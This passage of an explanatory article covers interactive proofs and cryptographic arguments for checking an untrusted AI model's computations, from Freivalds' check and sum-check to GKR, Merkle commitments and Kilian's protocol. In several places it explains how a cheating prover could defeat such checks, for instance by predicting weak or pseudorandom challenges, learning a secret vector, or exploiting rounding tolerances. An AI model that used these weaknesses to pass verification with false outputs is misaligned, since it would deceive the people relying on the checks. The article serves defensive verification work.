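# Interactive proofs and cryptographic arguments for checking untrusted AI computations

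## What is the difference between a proof and an argument?

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker party, the verifier, that a claim is true. The two exchange messages, with the verifier choosing some of its questions at random, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The prover can cheat only by luck, however much computing power it has. An interactive argument has the same form but a weaker guarantee, because the prover can also cheat by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard, such as factoring a very large number.

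Complexity theorists and cryptographers developed interactive proofs and cryptographic arguments in the 1980s, long before anyone wanted to use them to check AI models. They suit that use well because checking a model's work can take far more effort than anyone wants to put in. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a language model that writes a long legal contract. Somebody would have to read every passage to confirm that the contract is right, which is a lot of labour for a single training label. They treat the model as the prover and the human as the verifier. The prover can also be the company that runs the model, and the verifier can be a small trusted program.

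### A game with two balls

A dealer offers a customer two billiard balls and says one is red and the other green. The customer is colour-blind, so the balls look identical to him. He takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows the balls again and asks the dealer whether he swapped them.

If the balls do differ in colour, the dealer answers correctly every time. An honest dealer can therefore always get a true claim accepted, a property called *completeness*. If the balls have the same colour, the dealer sees the same thing whether or not they were swapped, so she can only guess. She is right half the time in one round, and her chance of being right in all twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, slightly less than one in a million. *Soundness* means that a false claim is almost never accepted, and the *soundness error* is the highest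 probability with which a cheating prover can get one accepted. Even a supercomputer would not help the dealer, because identical balls give her no information about the coin flip.

Now suppose the customer tosses all his coins beforehand, writes the results in cipher and leaves the paper on the table, so that the dealer can check afterwards that he scored her answers fairly. A dealer who can break the cipher during the game will know when he swapped the balls, and can pass every round even if both balls are red. This makes the protocol an argument rather than a proof, because the customer's confidence now depends on the assumption that the dealer lacks the computing power to break the cipher in that time.

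*Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes the same game played with two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph into the other. There are n! relabellings of n points, too many for the verifier to try. Instead, the verifier picks one of the graphs by a coin toss, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. A powerful prover can always tell if the graphs differ. If one is just a relabelling of the other, the prover can only guess and is right with probability 1/2, so the soundness error after k independent rounds is 1/2ᵏ.

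### The two definitions

In the exact definitions of these properties, a claim is the statement that a string of bits x belongs to a set L. For example, x might encode a program, an input and an output, and L would be the set of all such strings in which the program gives that output on that input.

The verifier must run in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of x. For n = 1,000, n² is a million, while 2ⁿ has more than 300 digits. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible".

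Protocols usually represent the computation as a *circuit*, a diagram without loops in which bits enter at one end, pass through AND, OR and NOT gates, and leave at the other. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. Many protocols replace the bits with elements of a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 6 form a finite field if every result wraps around at 7, so that 5 + 4 = 2. In this field 3 × 5 = 1, so dividing by 3 means multiplying by 5. The gates then add and multiply field elements. This suits neural networks, which largely add and multiply, and the sum-check protocol, the main tool against provers with unlimited computing power.

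With these terms, the definition of an interactive proof that Chen and colleagues use comes to two conditions:

- **Completeness.** For every x in L there is a prover strategy with which the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- **Soundness with error δ.** For every x outside L and for every prover strategy whatsoever, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ.

The probability comes only from the verifier's coin tosses. It does not average over provers or claims, so the bound covers even the worst false claim and the most effective cheating prover. It is also not the probability that an accepted claim is false, which depends on how many false claims people submit. With δ = 1/2²⁰, a prover that submits a million false claims should expect about one to be accepted, so designers aim for errors far smaller than a customer buying billiard balls would need. A rejection doesn't show that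 the claim is false, because the prover may have failed to prove a true one.

An interactive argument keeps all of this and changes the range of the words "every prover".

| | Interactive proof | Interactive argument |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the guarantee | statistical soundness | computational soundness |
| Claims covered | every false claim | every false claim |
| Provers covered | every prover | every prover that runs in time at most t |
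| Probability of acceptance | at most δ | at most ε |
| Condition | none | the hardness assumption holds |

The condition in the last row is needed because arguments only protect against provers with limited time. The limit protects the verifier only if cheating takes longer than the limit allows. Cryptographers assume this for the problems they rely on, but nobody has proved it yet. If a protocol is an argument but not a proof, there is a strategy that gets false claims accepted, and the verifier relies on no prover being able to carry it out in time.

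The usual hardness assumption concerns a *hash function*, which turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. There are more strings than fingerprints, so some different strings must share one. Two such strings are called a collision, and the assumption is that nobody can find one. In many arguments, the prover hashes a long string to make a commitment, a short message that is meant to stop it from switching to a different string later. A prover that knew a collision could answer one question using one string and the next question using the other.

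Cryptographers state how hard an attack is as a *security level* in bits, where λ bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^λ steps. Finding a collision in SHA-256 by trial takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which gives 128 bits. A machine that made a billion billion attempts per second would need some ten trillion years. The security level falls if someone finds a better algorithm. People also state statistical soundness in bits, so that an error of 1/2⁴⁰ counts as forty bits, and the two figures are easily confused. Forty bits of computational security is very little, since an ordinary computer can do 2⁴⁰ steps. But if the forty bits are statistical, a cheating prover has about one chance in a trillion of succeeding per conversation, however much computing it does.

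Theorists often state computational soundness without fixed numbers. In Chen and colleagues' version, every polynomial-time prover has a probability of success that is *negligible* in λ, meaning that as λ grows, it eventually drops below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and every further power. The prover may choose the false claim after seeing the protocol's public parameters. Anyone deploying a system needs the version with t and ε, because a bound that holds only "eventually" gives no guarantee at any particular key length.

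Proofs and arguments differ in which cheating strategies their soundness covers, not in how much power the honest prover needs. A protocol is *doubly efficient* if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation itself would take. The polynomial-time limit applies only to the honest prover. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* stresses that, unlike in an argument, soundness still covers all cheating strategies and not just the feasible ones. One would want this kind of proof for AI, where the honest prover is a real machine with limited resources and a dishonest one may have abilities that nobody has measured.

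### Where the two notions came from

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985) to study how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of its theorem. They compared an ordinary mathematical proof to one "written down in a book", whose author has to answer all possible questions in advance, and an interactive proof to one "explained in class", where listeners can ask questions. The verifier has to trust only its own random coin flips, and doesn't need to trust the machine giving the proof or even know what it is.

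László Babai independently presented a similar system at the same conference, but his aim was to classify certain problems about groups of matrices. In Babai and Moran's later account (1988), the verifier is King Arthur and the prover is Merlin, whose supernatural intellect Arthur recognises but whom he does not trust. Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses, whereas the verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues keeps its coins private. The game with the balls needs private coins, because a dealer who sees the coin can always answer correctly. Yet Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that the two systems can prove the same claims, though a given claim may need a different protocol in each.

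Arguments came from people who thought the all-powerful prover was a poor model of practice. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) aims to let a prover show that she knows a secret, such as the solution to a logical puzzle, without revealing anything about it. In the paper's main result, the verifier is safe as long as the prover cannot factor a large number, or solve a similar problem called the discrete logarithm, while the protocol runs. No amount of computing after the protocol ends lets her cheat.

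The word "argument" became established a little later. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) set out the new terminology and objected "very strongly" to colleagues who spoke of pseudo-proofs. They defined an argument as a protocol in which the verifier's faith in the claim must ultimately rest on an assumption. The assumption could be almost anything, such as that factoring is hard, that an unproved mathematical hypothesis is true, that quantum physics is right, or that two provers cannot talk to each other during questioning. The term is now used more narrowly, for protocols that rely on a limit on the prover's computing power. Brassard and Crépeau also pointed out that an attack that took months on a Cray supercomputer would not really matter, because the conversation would have ended long before the attack finished. This reasoning fails if the prover can prepare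 its attack in advance, or if it sends the whole argument as a single message whenever it chooses.

### Three claims about an AI system

Both guarantees concern a claim, so when someone offers a "proof" about an AI system, it matters which claim they mean. One might want to check at least three such claims.

An *execution claim* is the claim that a given model produced a given output on a given input. A customer who pays for a large model and suspects that the provider runs a cheaper one wants to check such a claim. The claim is entirely mathematical once someone has fixed the model's weights, the input and, if the model picks its words at random, the random seed. Gozon and Tian describe the general form, in which a prover shows that a program gives a certain result on encrypted values without revealing them. A company that wants to keep its weights secret could use such a proof.

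A *specification claim* is that the output meets a condition someone has written down exactly, such as that a list is in order, that a piece of code does what its formal description requires, or that one number divides another. In the lecture that Gozon and Tian record, the claim is that the model's output equals the true answer to the question, and soundness means that on any input, the verifier accepts a wrong output with probability at most δ, no matter which prover defends it. This is a stronger guarantee than a benchmark can offer, because a score of 90% is an average over many questions and doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct.

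An *approval claim* is a claim that a careful human judge would approve of the output, as in the case of the legal contract. Nobody can write the judge's verdict as a circuit, so theorists treat the judge as an oracle, a black box that a computation can query but not inspect.

An execution claim implies neither of the others. Suppose that a model multiplies two ten-digit numbers and gets a digit wrong. The provider can still prove that the model gave this answer, and by completeness the verifier will accept the proof because the execution claim is true. The same holds if the model writes a contract that cites a nonexistent court case. Conversely, a pocket calculator that finds the right product satisfies the specification even though the model never ran. Execution would imply correctness if there were also a theorem that the model meets the specification on every input, but nobody has such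 a theorem for a general-purpose language model.

Meeting a specification is also different from getting a judge's approval. Code can satisfy its specification and still delete the user's files if the specification's author forgot to forbid that, and a careful judge can approve a long mathematical proof after missing a gap in it.

### Formal proofs as the one-message case

Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic. Such a proof is the simplest case of an interactive proof. The prover sends one message, the verifier tosses no coins, and if the kernel is correct, the soundness error is zero against every prover. Goldwasser and colleagues started from this case, which complexity theorists call NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a verifier can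 check in polynomial time. The check does not depend on who found the certificate or how, so a certificate that passes is as good from an untrusted model as from a mathematician.

The proviso about the kernel has some importance. So does the choice of formal statement, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may differ from what its author intended. Babai and Moran discussed the first concern for computer-assisted proofs such as that of the Four Colour Theorem. They judged an undetected hardware failure highly unlikely but a software error "quite possible". They compared such proofs with a randomised test of whether a 300-digit number is prime. If the number is not prime, each run exposes it with a probability above one half, so it survives a thousand runs with a probability below 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, much less than the probability that cosmic rays flip critical bits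 in the computer. A soundness error that small is hardly different from none, and a bug in the verifier is the more pressing danger for either kind of check.

Anyone can recheck a formal certificate years later, whereas a record of an interactive proof convinces only those who trust that the verifier tossed its coins fairly. The certificate's drawback is its length. The obvious certificate for an execution claim lists the value at every gate of the circuit, and checking that list takes the verifier about as much work as running the network. Interaction alone would not shorten it. As Gozon and Tian note, if the verifier tosses no coins, the prover could work out all the verifier's questions beforehand and send the whole exchange as one message. Any saving has to come from questions that the prover cannot predict.

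## How can a weak checker catch a prover with unlimited computing power?

A verifier can avoid most of its work by asking one random question. The simplest case is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check such a product with a small fraction of the work needed to compute it.

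### Freivalds' check

A layer of a neural network stores its weights in a matrix W. To process a batch of inputs, the machine writes each input as a column of a matrix X and computes WX. Suppose W and X are both 4,096 by 4,096. Computing WX by the schoolbook method then takes 4096³ multiplications, about 69 billion.

The prover sends a matrix Y and claims that Y = WX. The verifier picks a random vector r of 4,096 numbers and tests whether Yr = W(Xr). It computes the vector Xr first and then multiplies W by it, so it never multiplies two large matrices. The test takes three matrix-vector products of about 17 million multiplications each, or about 50 million in total. Computing WX in full takes about 1,365 times as many.

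If Y is right, the two sides agree for every r. If Y is wrong, some row of the difference Y − WX has a nonzero entry. Once the other numbers in r are fixed, exactly one value of the number that multiplies this entry makes the row's product with r zero. A wrong Y therefore passes with probability at most 1/p in a field with p elements. With about 2⁶¹ elements, each of which fits in one word of an ordinary computer's memory, this probability is less than one in two billion billion.

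The verifier must not reveal r before it has received Y. If r were (1, 1, …, 1), the test would compare only row sums, and a prover who knew this could add 1 to one entry of Y, subtract 1 from another in the same row, and still pass.

How much the check saves depends on the number of columns:

| Columns checked together | Multiplications to compute WX | Multiplications to check Y | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
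| 1 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | none |
| 32 | 537 million | 17.0 million | about 32 times |
| 4,096 | 68.7 billion | 50.3 million | about 1,365 times |

With one column, the verifier saves no work, because it still has to read all 16.8 million weights and could do the multiplication itself in that time. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token adds one column to these products. A customer who checks each token as it arrives therefore gains nothing. Someone who checks a finished text of 4,096 tokens can check them all as one batch, because the tokens that precede each one are already known. A provider that serves many customers at once can batch their requests in the same way.

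A verifier that will use the same weights for a long time can also read them in advance. It picks a secret random vector s, computes the row sW once, and stores both. When the prover later claims that y = Wx for a single column x, the verifier compares s·y with (sW)·x, which takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 17 million. This works only while s stays secret, because a prover that knew s could add to y any error e with s·e = 0.

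Freivalds' check verifies one matrix product at a time. A neural network computes many, with other operations in between, so the prover would have to send the verifier the result of every product. Checking a whole computation without receiving all the intermediate results requires a more general method.

### Why two different polynomials rarely agree

In Freivalds' check, one wrong entry among 17 million changes the outcome for almost every choice of r. Polynomials can spread out an error in the same way.

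A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable, such as X³ + 2X + 5 with degree 3, has at most d roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree on at most d points, because their difference also has degree at most d and is zero wherever they agree. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. If the verifier picks a random element of a field F with |F| elements, the two polynomials agree there with probability at most d/|F|.

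If two files of a million characters differ in a single character, comparing a few random characters would almost certainly miss the difference. But if a checker uses the characters of each file as the coefficients of a polynomial, the two polynomials agree at fewer than a million points. If the checker then compares the polynomials at one random point in a field of 2⁶¹ elements, the chance of missing the difference is less than one in a trillion.

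The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* extends this to several variables. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so x²y + 4y has total degree 3. Two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, however many variables they have. Jack Schwartz and Richard Zippel found the lemma independently, a year after Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published a version of it.

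The verifier has to reject any polynomial whose degree is higher than the protocol allows. Without this limit, a prover working in a field of 101 elements could use a polynomial of degree at most 100 to match any values it chose at all 101 points.

### The sum-check protocol, with an honest and a dishonest prover

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan presented the sum-check protocol in 1990. In this protocol, the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g over all inputs made of zeros and ones. If g has v variables, there are 2ᵛ such inputs, too many for the verifier to compute the sum itself. The verifier can, however, evaluate g at one point.

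The protocol removes one variable per round. In the first round the prover leaves the first variable open, adds up g over all zero-one values of the others, and sends the result, a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. Then it picks a random field element as its *challenge* and substitutes it for the variable, which leaves a new claim about a sum with one variable fewer. After the last round no sum is left, and the verifier checks the remaining claim by evaluating g at the point made up of its challenges.

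For example, let g(x, y) = xy + 3x + 2 over the field of 101 elements, where results wrap around at 101. The values of g at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 2, 2, 5 and 6, so the true sum is 15. The honest first message is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 4. A dishonest prover that claims the sum is 16 cannot send this polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 add to 15. It can send 8X + 4 instead. The table shows both provers when the verifier's challenges are 5 and 7.

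| Step | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 15 | 16 |
| First message | 7X + 4 | 8X + 4 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 11 = 15 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| New claim after challenge 5 | 39 | 44 |
| Second message | 5Y + 17 | 10Y + 17 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 17 + 22 = 39 | 17 + 27 = 44 |
| New claim after challenge 7 | 52 | 87 |
| Verifier's own value g(5, 7) | 52, so it accepts | 52, so it rejects |

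The cheating prover passes every test until the last one. Its first message, 8X + 4, agrees with the honest 7X + 4 only at X = 0. If the first challenge had been 0, both would have given 4, and the prover could have answered truthfully from then on. Any other challenge leaves it with another false claim, so it has to send another false line in the second round, which again agrees with the honest one at no more than one point. In each round, at most one of the 101 possible challenges lets the prover avoid another false claim, so the soundness error is at most 2/101, just under 2%.

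In general, for v variables and degree at most d in each, the error is at most vd/|F|. A field of 101 elements is far too small for real use. With 40 variables, degree 2 in each, and a field of 2⁶¹ elements, the error is below 1 in 10¹⁶. The sum has about a trillion terms, but the verifier only receives 40 polynomials with three coefficients each and evaluates g once.

### IP = PSPACE, and a prover nobody can build

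Sum-check applies to logic as well as arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x, and these two can express every other logical connective. Any logical formula can therefore be turned into a polynomial that is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The polynomial's sum over all zero-one inputs is the number of solutions, so a prover can use sum-check to show that a formula has no solution. Nobody knows a form of short written certificate that can prove this for every formula without a solution.

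According to *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026), the protocol came out of work on such counting problems and showed that interactive proofs were far more powerful than researchers had believed. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, even if it takes exponential time. Problems outside PSPACE have no interactive proofs, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations and work out how often the best prover would succeed. Complexity theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE. The theorem applies to computations that are fully written down and, as Chen and colleagues point out, does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle.

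The verifier in Shamir's protocol is fast, but the honest prover has to go through about 2ᴺ cases for a formula of N variables. For N = 100, this number has 31 digits. Thaler (2017) remarks in his lecture notes, *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, that no real-world entity can play this prover. Restricting the protocol to easy problems doesn't help enough. Even for problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory, the honest prover's time grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the input size. For n = 1,000, log n is about 10, and n¹⁰ is already a 1 followed by thirty zeros.

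### Checking a circuit one layer at a time

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gave the first doubly efficient protocol for a broad class of computations, meaning that its honest prover runs in polynomial time. The protocol, usually called GKR after its inventors, works through the circuit from the output back to the input and runs a sum-check for each layer, whereas earlier protocols turned an entire computation into one huge algebraic expression.

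The gates are arranged in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input in layer d, so that each gate adds or multiplies two values from the next layer. Each gate in a layer has a binary label. The *multilinear extension* of a layer is the only polynomial that has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals each gate's value at that gate's label. The polynomial g above is the extension of a layer of four gates with values 2, 2, 5 and 6. It is also defined at points that are not gate labels, and equals 52 at (5, 7), for example. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, changing even one gate's value changes the extension at almost every point.

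Write Vᵢ for the extension of layer i. The protocol rests on an equation between neighbouring layers, given here in the form Thaler uses:

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) · Vᵢ₊₁(c) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of labels b and c in layer i + 1. The polynomials addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. When z, b and c are labels of gates, addᵢ(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. multᵢ does the same for multiplication. So when z is the label of a gate, all terms except one are zero, and the equation gives the gate's value as the sum or product of its two inputs. Since both sides have degree at most 1 in each variable of z and agree on all labels, they agree at every point.

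The protocol then goes as follows.

1. The prover sends the claimed output. If the circuit has several outputs, the verifier evaluates the extension of the claimed values at a random point. Either way it now has a claim about one value of V₀.
2. The two parties run sum-check on the right-hand side of the equation. At the end the verifier needs the values of V₁ at two random points, one in place of b and one in place of c. It cannot compute them without running the circuit, so the prover supplies them.
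3. The verifier merges the two new claims into one. It draws the straight line through the two points, and the prover sends a polynomial that supposedly gives V₁ along the whole line. The verifier checks that this polynomial matches the two values just supplied, picks a random point on the line and keeps only the claim about that point.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further layer. The last claim is about the extension of the input, which the verifier can compute from the input alone.

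Without step 3, the number of claims would double at each layer, reaching 2¹⁰⁰ after a hundred layers. If the original output is false, every later claim is also false unless a challenge happens to hit one of the few points where two different polynomials agree.

Thaler gives the costs for a circuit with n inputs, depth d and S gates, where polylog(S) stands for some fixed power of log S and O(…) ignores constant factors:

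| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rounds | d · polylog(S) |
| Communication | d · polylog(S) field elements |
| Verifier's time | O(n + d · polylog(S)) |
| Honest prover's time | polynomial in S |

The original theorem of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum has a looser bound on the verifier's time, n · poly(d, log S), and a soundness error of 1/2, which can be reduced by repeating the protocol. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler later reduced the powers of log S to log S and cut the prover's time to O(S log S), so proving a computation takes only a logarithmic factor longer than running it.

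For example, a circuit with a hundred layers of 2²⁴ gates each has about 1.7 billion gates. A label has 24 bits, so each layer needs 48 rounds of sum-check, with three field elements per round, and one more message of 25 elements for the line. The whole protocol takes 16,900 field elements, or about 135 kilobytes in a field of 2⁶¹ elements. The soundness error is roughly 12,000/2⁶¹, less than one in a hundred trillion.

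The verifier never looks at most of the gates, so it needs another way to evaluate addᵢ and multᵢ. If the wiring follows a regular pattern, a short formula gives their values. Thaler lists matrix multiplication and the Fast Fourier Transform among the circuits for which this takes time O(log S). The general theorem requires only a program that can describe any part of the circuit using memory logarithmic in the circuit's size. In that case, the verifier also asks the prover for the values of addᵢ and multᵢ, and the prover proves them with a simpler version of the same protocol. For a circuit with no pattern, the verifier has to read the whole description once before the conversation starts.

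Depth is the main limit on how much work the verifier saves. If every step of a computation depends on the one before, its depth is close to its size, and checking it takes the verifier about as much work as running it. Neural networks suit the protocol better because each layer does many multiplications in parallel.

### Rounded numbers

GKR works with exact arithmetic in a finite field, whereas neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which machines round after every operation. The usual solution is to scale and round the values into field elements. The proof then applies to the rounded computation and does not directly bound how far the rounded result is from the exact one.

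A cheating prover could fool the same protocol if it ran on rounded numbers and allowed a small tolerance in each test. Unlike in a finite field, a nonzero polynomial over the real numbers may be close to zero at a random point without being zero there, so the prover could shrink its error a little in each round until it fits within the tolerance. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of GKR that avoids this by using two thresholds. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claimed output is within the smaller threshold of the exact result. With high probability, it rejects any output further away than the larger threshold, whatever the prover's computing power. There is no guarantee for outputs between the two thresholds.

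To control the errors, Das and colleagues use complex numbers and keep every challenge on the unit circle, where they can bound how often a polynomial gets small. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output stays above the tolerance at each later step. The number of bits of precision that suffices for their protocol grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth, so deep networks could require a lot of computation. The circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so one would first have to approximate a network's other functions with polynomials.

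### Why more computing power does not help

Suppose the cheating prover in the small example could try every possible second message before sending one. After the challenge 5, it has to defend the false value 44. It could find the line 59Y + 43, whose values at 0 and 1 are 43 and 1 (because 102 wraps around to 1), which add up to 44. At Y = 7 the line equals 52, the same as g(5, 7), so the verifier accepts if the next challenge is 7.

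But 59Y + 43 agrees with the honest line only at 7. Other messages succeed on other challenges, but none succeeds on more than one. An exhaustive search only lets the prover choose which challenge its message will succeed on, because the verifier draws the challenge after receiving the message. The bound depends on the number of roots a polynomial can have, which is the same however much computing power the prover has.

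GKR's guarantee does not rely on the prover being unable to find something like a hash collision. A faster computer or a better algorithm therefore can't break its guarantee, and nobody has to estimate what an untrusted AI model could compute.

### What the verifier has to provide

The guarantee is free of assumptions about the prover, but it does ask several things of the verifier.

**The challenges must be unpredictable and sent in the right order.** The prover must commit to each message before it learns the next challenge. The challenges don't have to stay secret after that, and in both sum-check and GKR the verifier sends them openly. They also don't have to be perfectly uniform. If no value has a probability above 1/2⁵⁰, given everything the prover has seen so far, the error in each round is at most d/2⁵⁰. For the circuit with 1.7 billion gates, this would raise the total error to about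 one in ninety billion.

That same circuit needs about 4,900 exchanges between the prover and the verifier, one after another. If each takes 50 milliseconds over a network, the verifier waits about four minutes, even though the messages are small. The verifier also has to be present while the prover answers, which is awkward if millions of customers want to check the same model.

**Access to the input.** In the last step of GKR, the verifier evaluates the extension of the input, which depends on every input value. For an execution claim about a neural network, the input includes the weights unless they are built into the circuit. If each token uses every weight, producing one token takes about one multiplication per weight, so a verifier that must read all the weights saves little work. Freivalds' check has the same problem with a single column, and in both cases a large batch spreads the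 reading over many tokens.

The verifier can do some of this work beforehand, because the points at which it needs the wiring and the input depend only on its own challenges. It can choose the challenges in advance, compute the values it will need, and store them in a small table. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the table is safe to use for only one conversation. The verifier has to reveal its challenges during that conversation, so the prover would know them all at the start of a second one. The precomputed version of Freivalds' check does not have this problem, because the verifier never sends the secret vector s.

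A verifier that reads only part of the input has to accept a weaker guarantee. Chen and colleagues build on *interactive proofs of proximity*, in which the verifier reads a small sample of the input's bits. It is guaranteed to reject with high probability only if the input differs in a sizeable fraction of its bits from every input for which the claim is true. If this fraction were 1%, a prover could alter many millions of weights in a model with several billion and still pass. The verifier can avoid both reading the whole input and weakening the guarantee by having someone commit to the weights once, but a short commitment again relies on a hardness assumption.

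### Challenges from a pseudorandom generator

The example circuit uses about 300,000 random bits per conversation. Programs usually produce that many by stretching a short random *seed* with a *pseudorandom generator* instead of taking them all directly from a physical source. The generator is an algorithm whose output is meant to look random to every feasible test.

This means the protocol is no longer sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, so by the definitions above it has become an argument. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and each challenge has 61. After three challenges the prover has seen 183 bits, and most likely only one seed fits them. An unlimited prover can try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, find the right one and work out every later challenge. It then needs to send only one more false message, chosen to agree with the honest one at the next challenge, as 59Y + 43 did at 7. After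 that, all its claims are true and it can answer honestly.

Against provers with limited computing power, using a good pseudorandom generator to choose the challenges weakens security very little. If such a prover could cheat successfully noticeably more often with pseudorandom challenges than with truly random ones, running the protocol with it and checking whether the verifier accepts would be a feasible test for telling them apart, but a good generator passes every feasible test.

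In practice, carelessly generated randomness is a bigger danger than an exhaustive search of 2¹²⁸ seeds. If a program takes its seed from the clock and only 32 bits are unknown, a laptop can try all four billion possibilities. Some generators were not designed to resist an adversary. Anyone who sees 624 outputs of 32 bits from the Mersenne Twister, which Python's standard `random` module uses, can work out its entire internal state and compute the rest. A verifier that restarts from a saved copy of its memory may repeat old challenges that the prover already knows.

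For the full guarantee, the verifier has to draw its challenges from a physical source, such as electrical noise in a chip, that the prover can neither read nor influence. This is hard to assume when the prover is an AI model running on the same machine as the verifier. The Fiat–Shamir transformation drops the secrecy requirement and lets the prover compute the challenges itself by hashing the conversation so far.

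## What does a checker gain by guarding only against bounded provers?

GKR protects the verifier against every prover, but the verifier has to read the whole input, including a model's weights, and stay connected for thousands of exchanges. A verifier that guards only against provers with limited computing power can avoid both. It can check one short message at any time, and the prover can keep the weights secret. These benefits all start from a way for the prover to commit to a very long string with a very short message.

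### Committing to a model with one hash

Ralph Merkle found such a method in the late 1970s, now called a *Merkle tree*. Suppose a company has a model with 8.6 billion 16-bit weights, stored in a 17-gigabyte file. The company splits the file into 2²⁹ blocks of 32 bytes, joins neighbouring blocks in pairs, and hashes each pair with SHA-256 to produce one new 32-byte block. It repeats this with the new blocks until, after 29 rounds in total, only one block remains, called the *root*. The company publishes the root as its commitment.

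Later the company can reveal any block without sending the whole file. In a small tree with eight blocks, a to h, a customer might ask for c. The company sends c together with d, the hash of a and b, and the value that covers e to h. The customer hashes c with d, hashes the result with the value for a and b, hashes that with the value for e to h, and compares the final hash with the root. The three extra values are the *authentication path* of c. In the large tree a path has 29 values, so revealing one block means sending 960 bytes and computing 29 hashes.

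Suppose the company could open the same place as two different blocks. The customer's two calculations would start from different values and end at the same root, so at some level two different inputs must have the same hash, and the company would have found a collision. A commitment is *binding* if its maker cannot open it in two ways, so a Merkle tree is binding as long as nobody can find collisions.

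### Proofs that a verifier can spot-check

Opening a few places helps only if those places can reveal an error when the claim is false. In Gozon and Tian's example, the prover claims it can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It commits to the colour of every point, the verifier picks a line at random, and the prover opens the two ends. If no such colouring exists, at least one line has the same colour at both ends, so the verifier catches the false claim with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of lines. Without the commitment, the prover could wait until the verifier picked a line, then name two different colours and pass every time.

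If the graph has a million lines, one question may have only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a false claim, so the verifier would have to repeat the test millions of times. A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a longer, redundant version of the evidence that makes errors much easier to find. The verifier reads a few places in it at random. A true claim has a proof that always passes, while any string offered as proof of a false claim fails with probability at least 1/2, so k independent checks miss the false claim with probability at most 1/2ᵏ.

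The *PCP theorem* of 1992 states that every claim in NP has a PCP of polynomial length, of which the verifier reads only a constant number of bits per check. That number is the same for a graph with a million lines as for one with a trillion. The redundancy comes from polynomials, which spread a single error over almost all places, as they do in GKR.

The evidence for an execution claim can be a record of the whole computation. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, Micali (2000) has the prover run the program, write down the machine's state after every step and convert this record into a PCP. As he points out, the PCP alone saves the verifier no time. It is longer than the original record, and the verifier would have to receive all of it to be sure that the prover did not make up its answers after seeing the questions.

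### Kilian's protocol

Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, solved this problem by having the prover commit to the PCP with a Merkle tree. Leaving out the parts that keep the evidence secret, the protocol has five steps:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and tells the prover which one it is.
2. The prover converts its evidence into a PCP, builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the root.
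3. The verifier tosses the coins for the PCP check and sends the results.
4. The prover works out which places these coins select and sends the values there with their authentication paths.
5. The verifier checks every path against the root and then runs the PCP check on the values.

Suppose the PCP has 2⁴⁰ places, about a trillion, and the verifier reads ten of them per check. Eighty checks reduce the PCP's error to 1/2⁸⁰ and require 800 openings. Each opening is 41 values of 32 bytes, so the prover sends about one megabyte in total. Doubling the PCP's length would add one value to each opening, or only about 26 kilobytes in total.

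Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, bound the soundness error by a sum of three terms:

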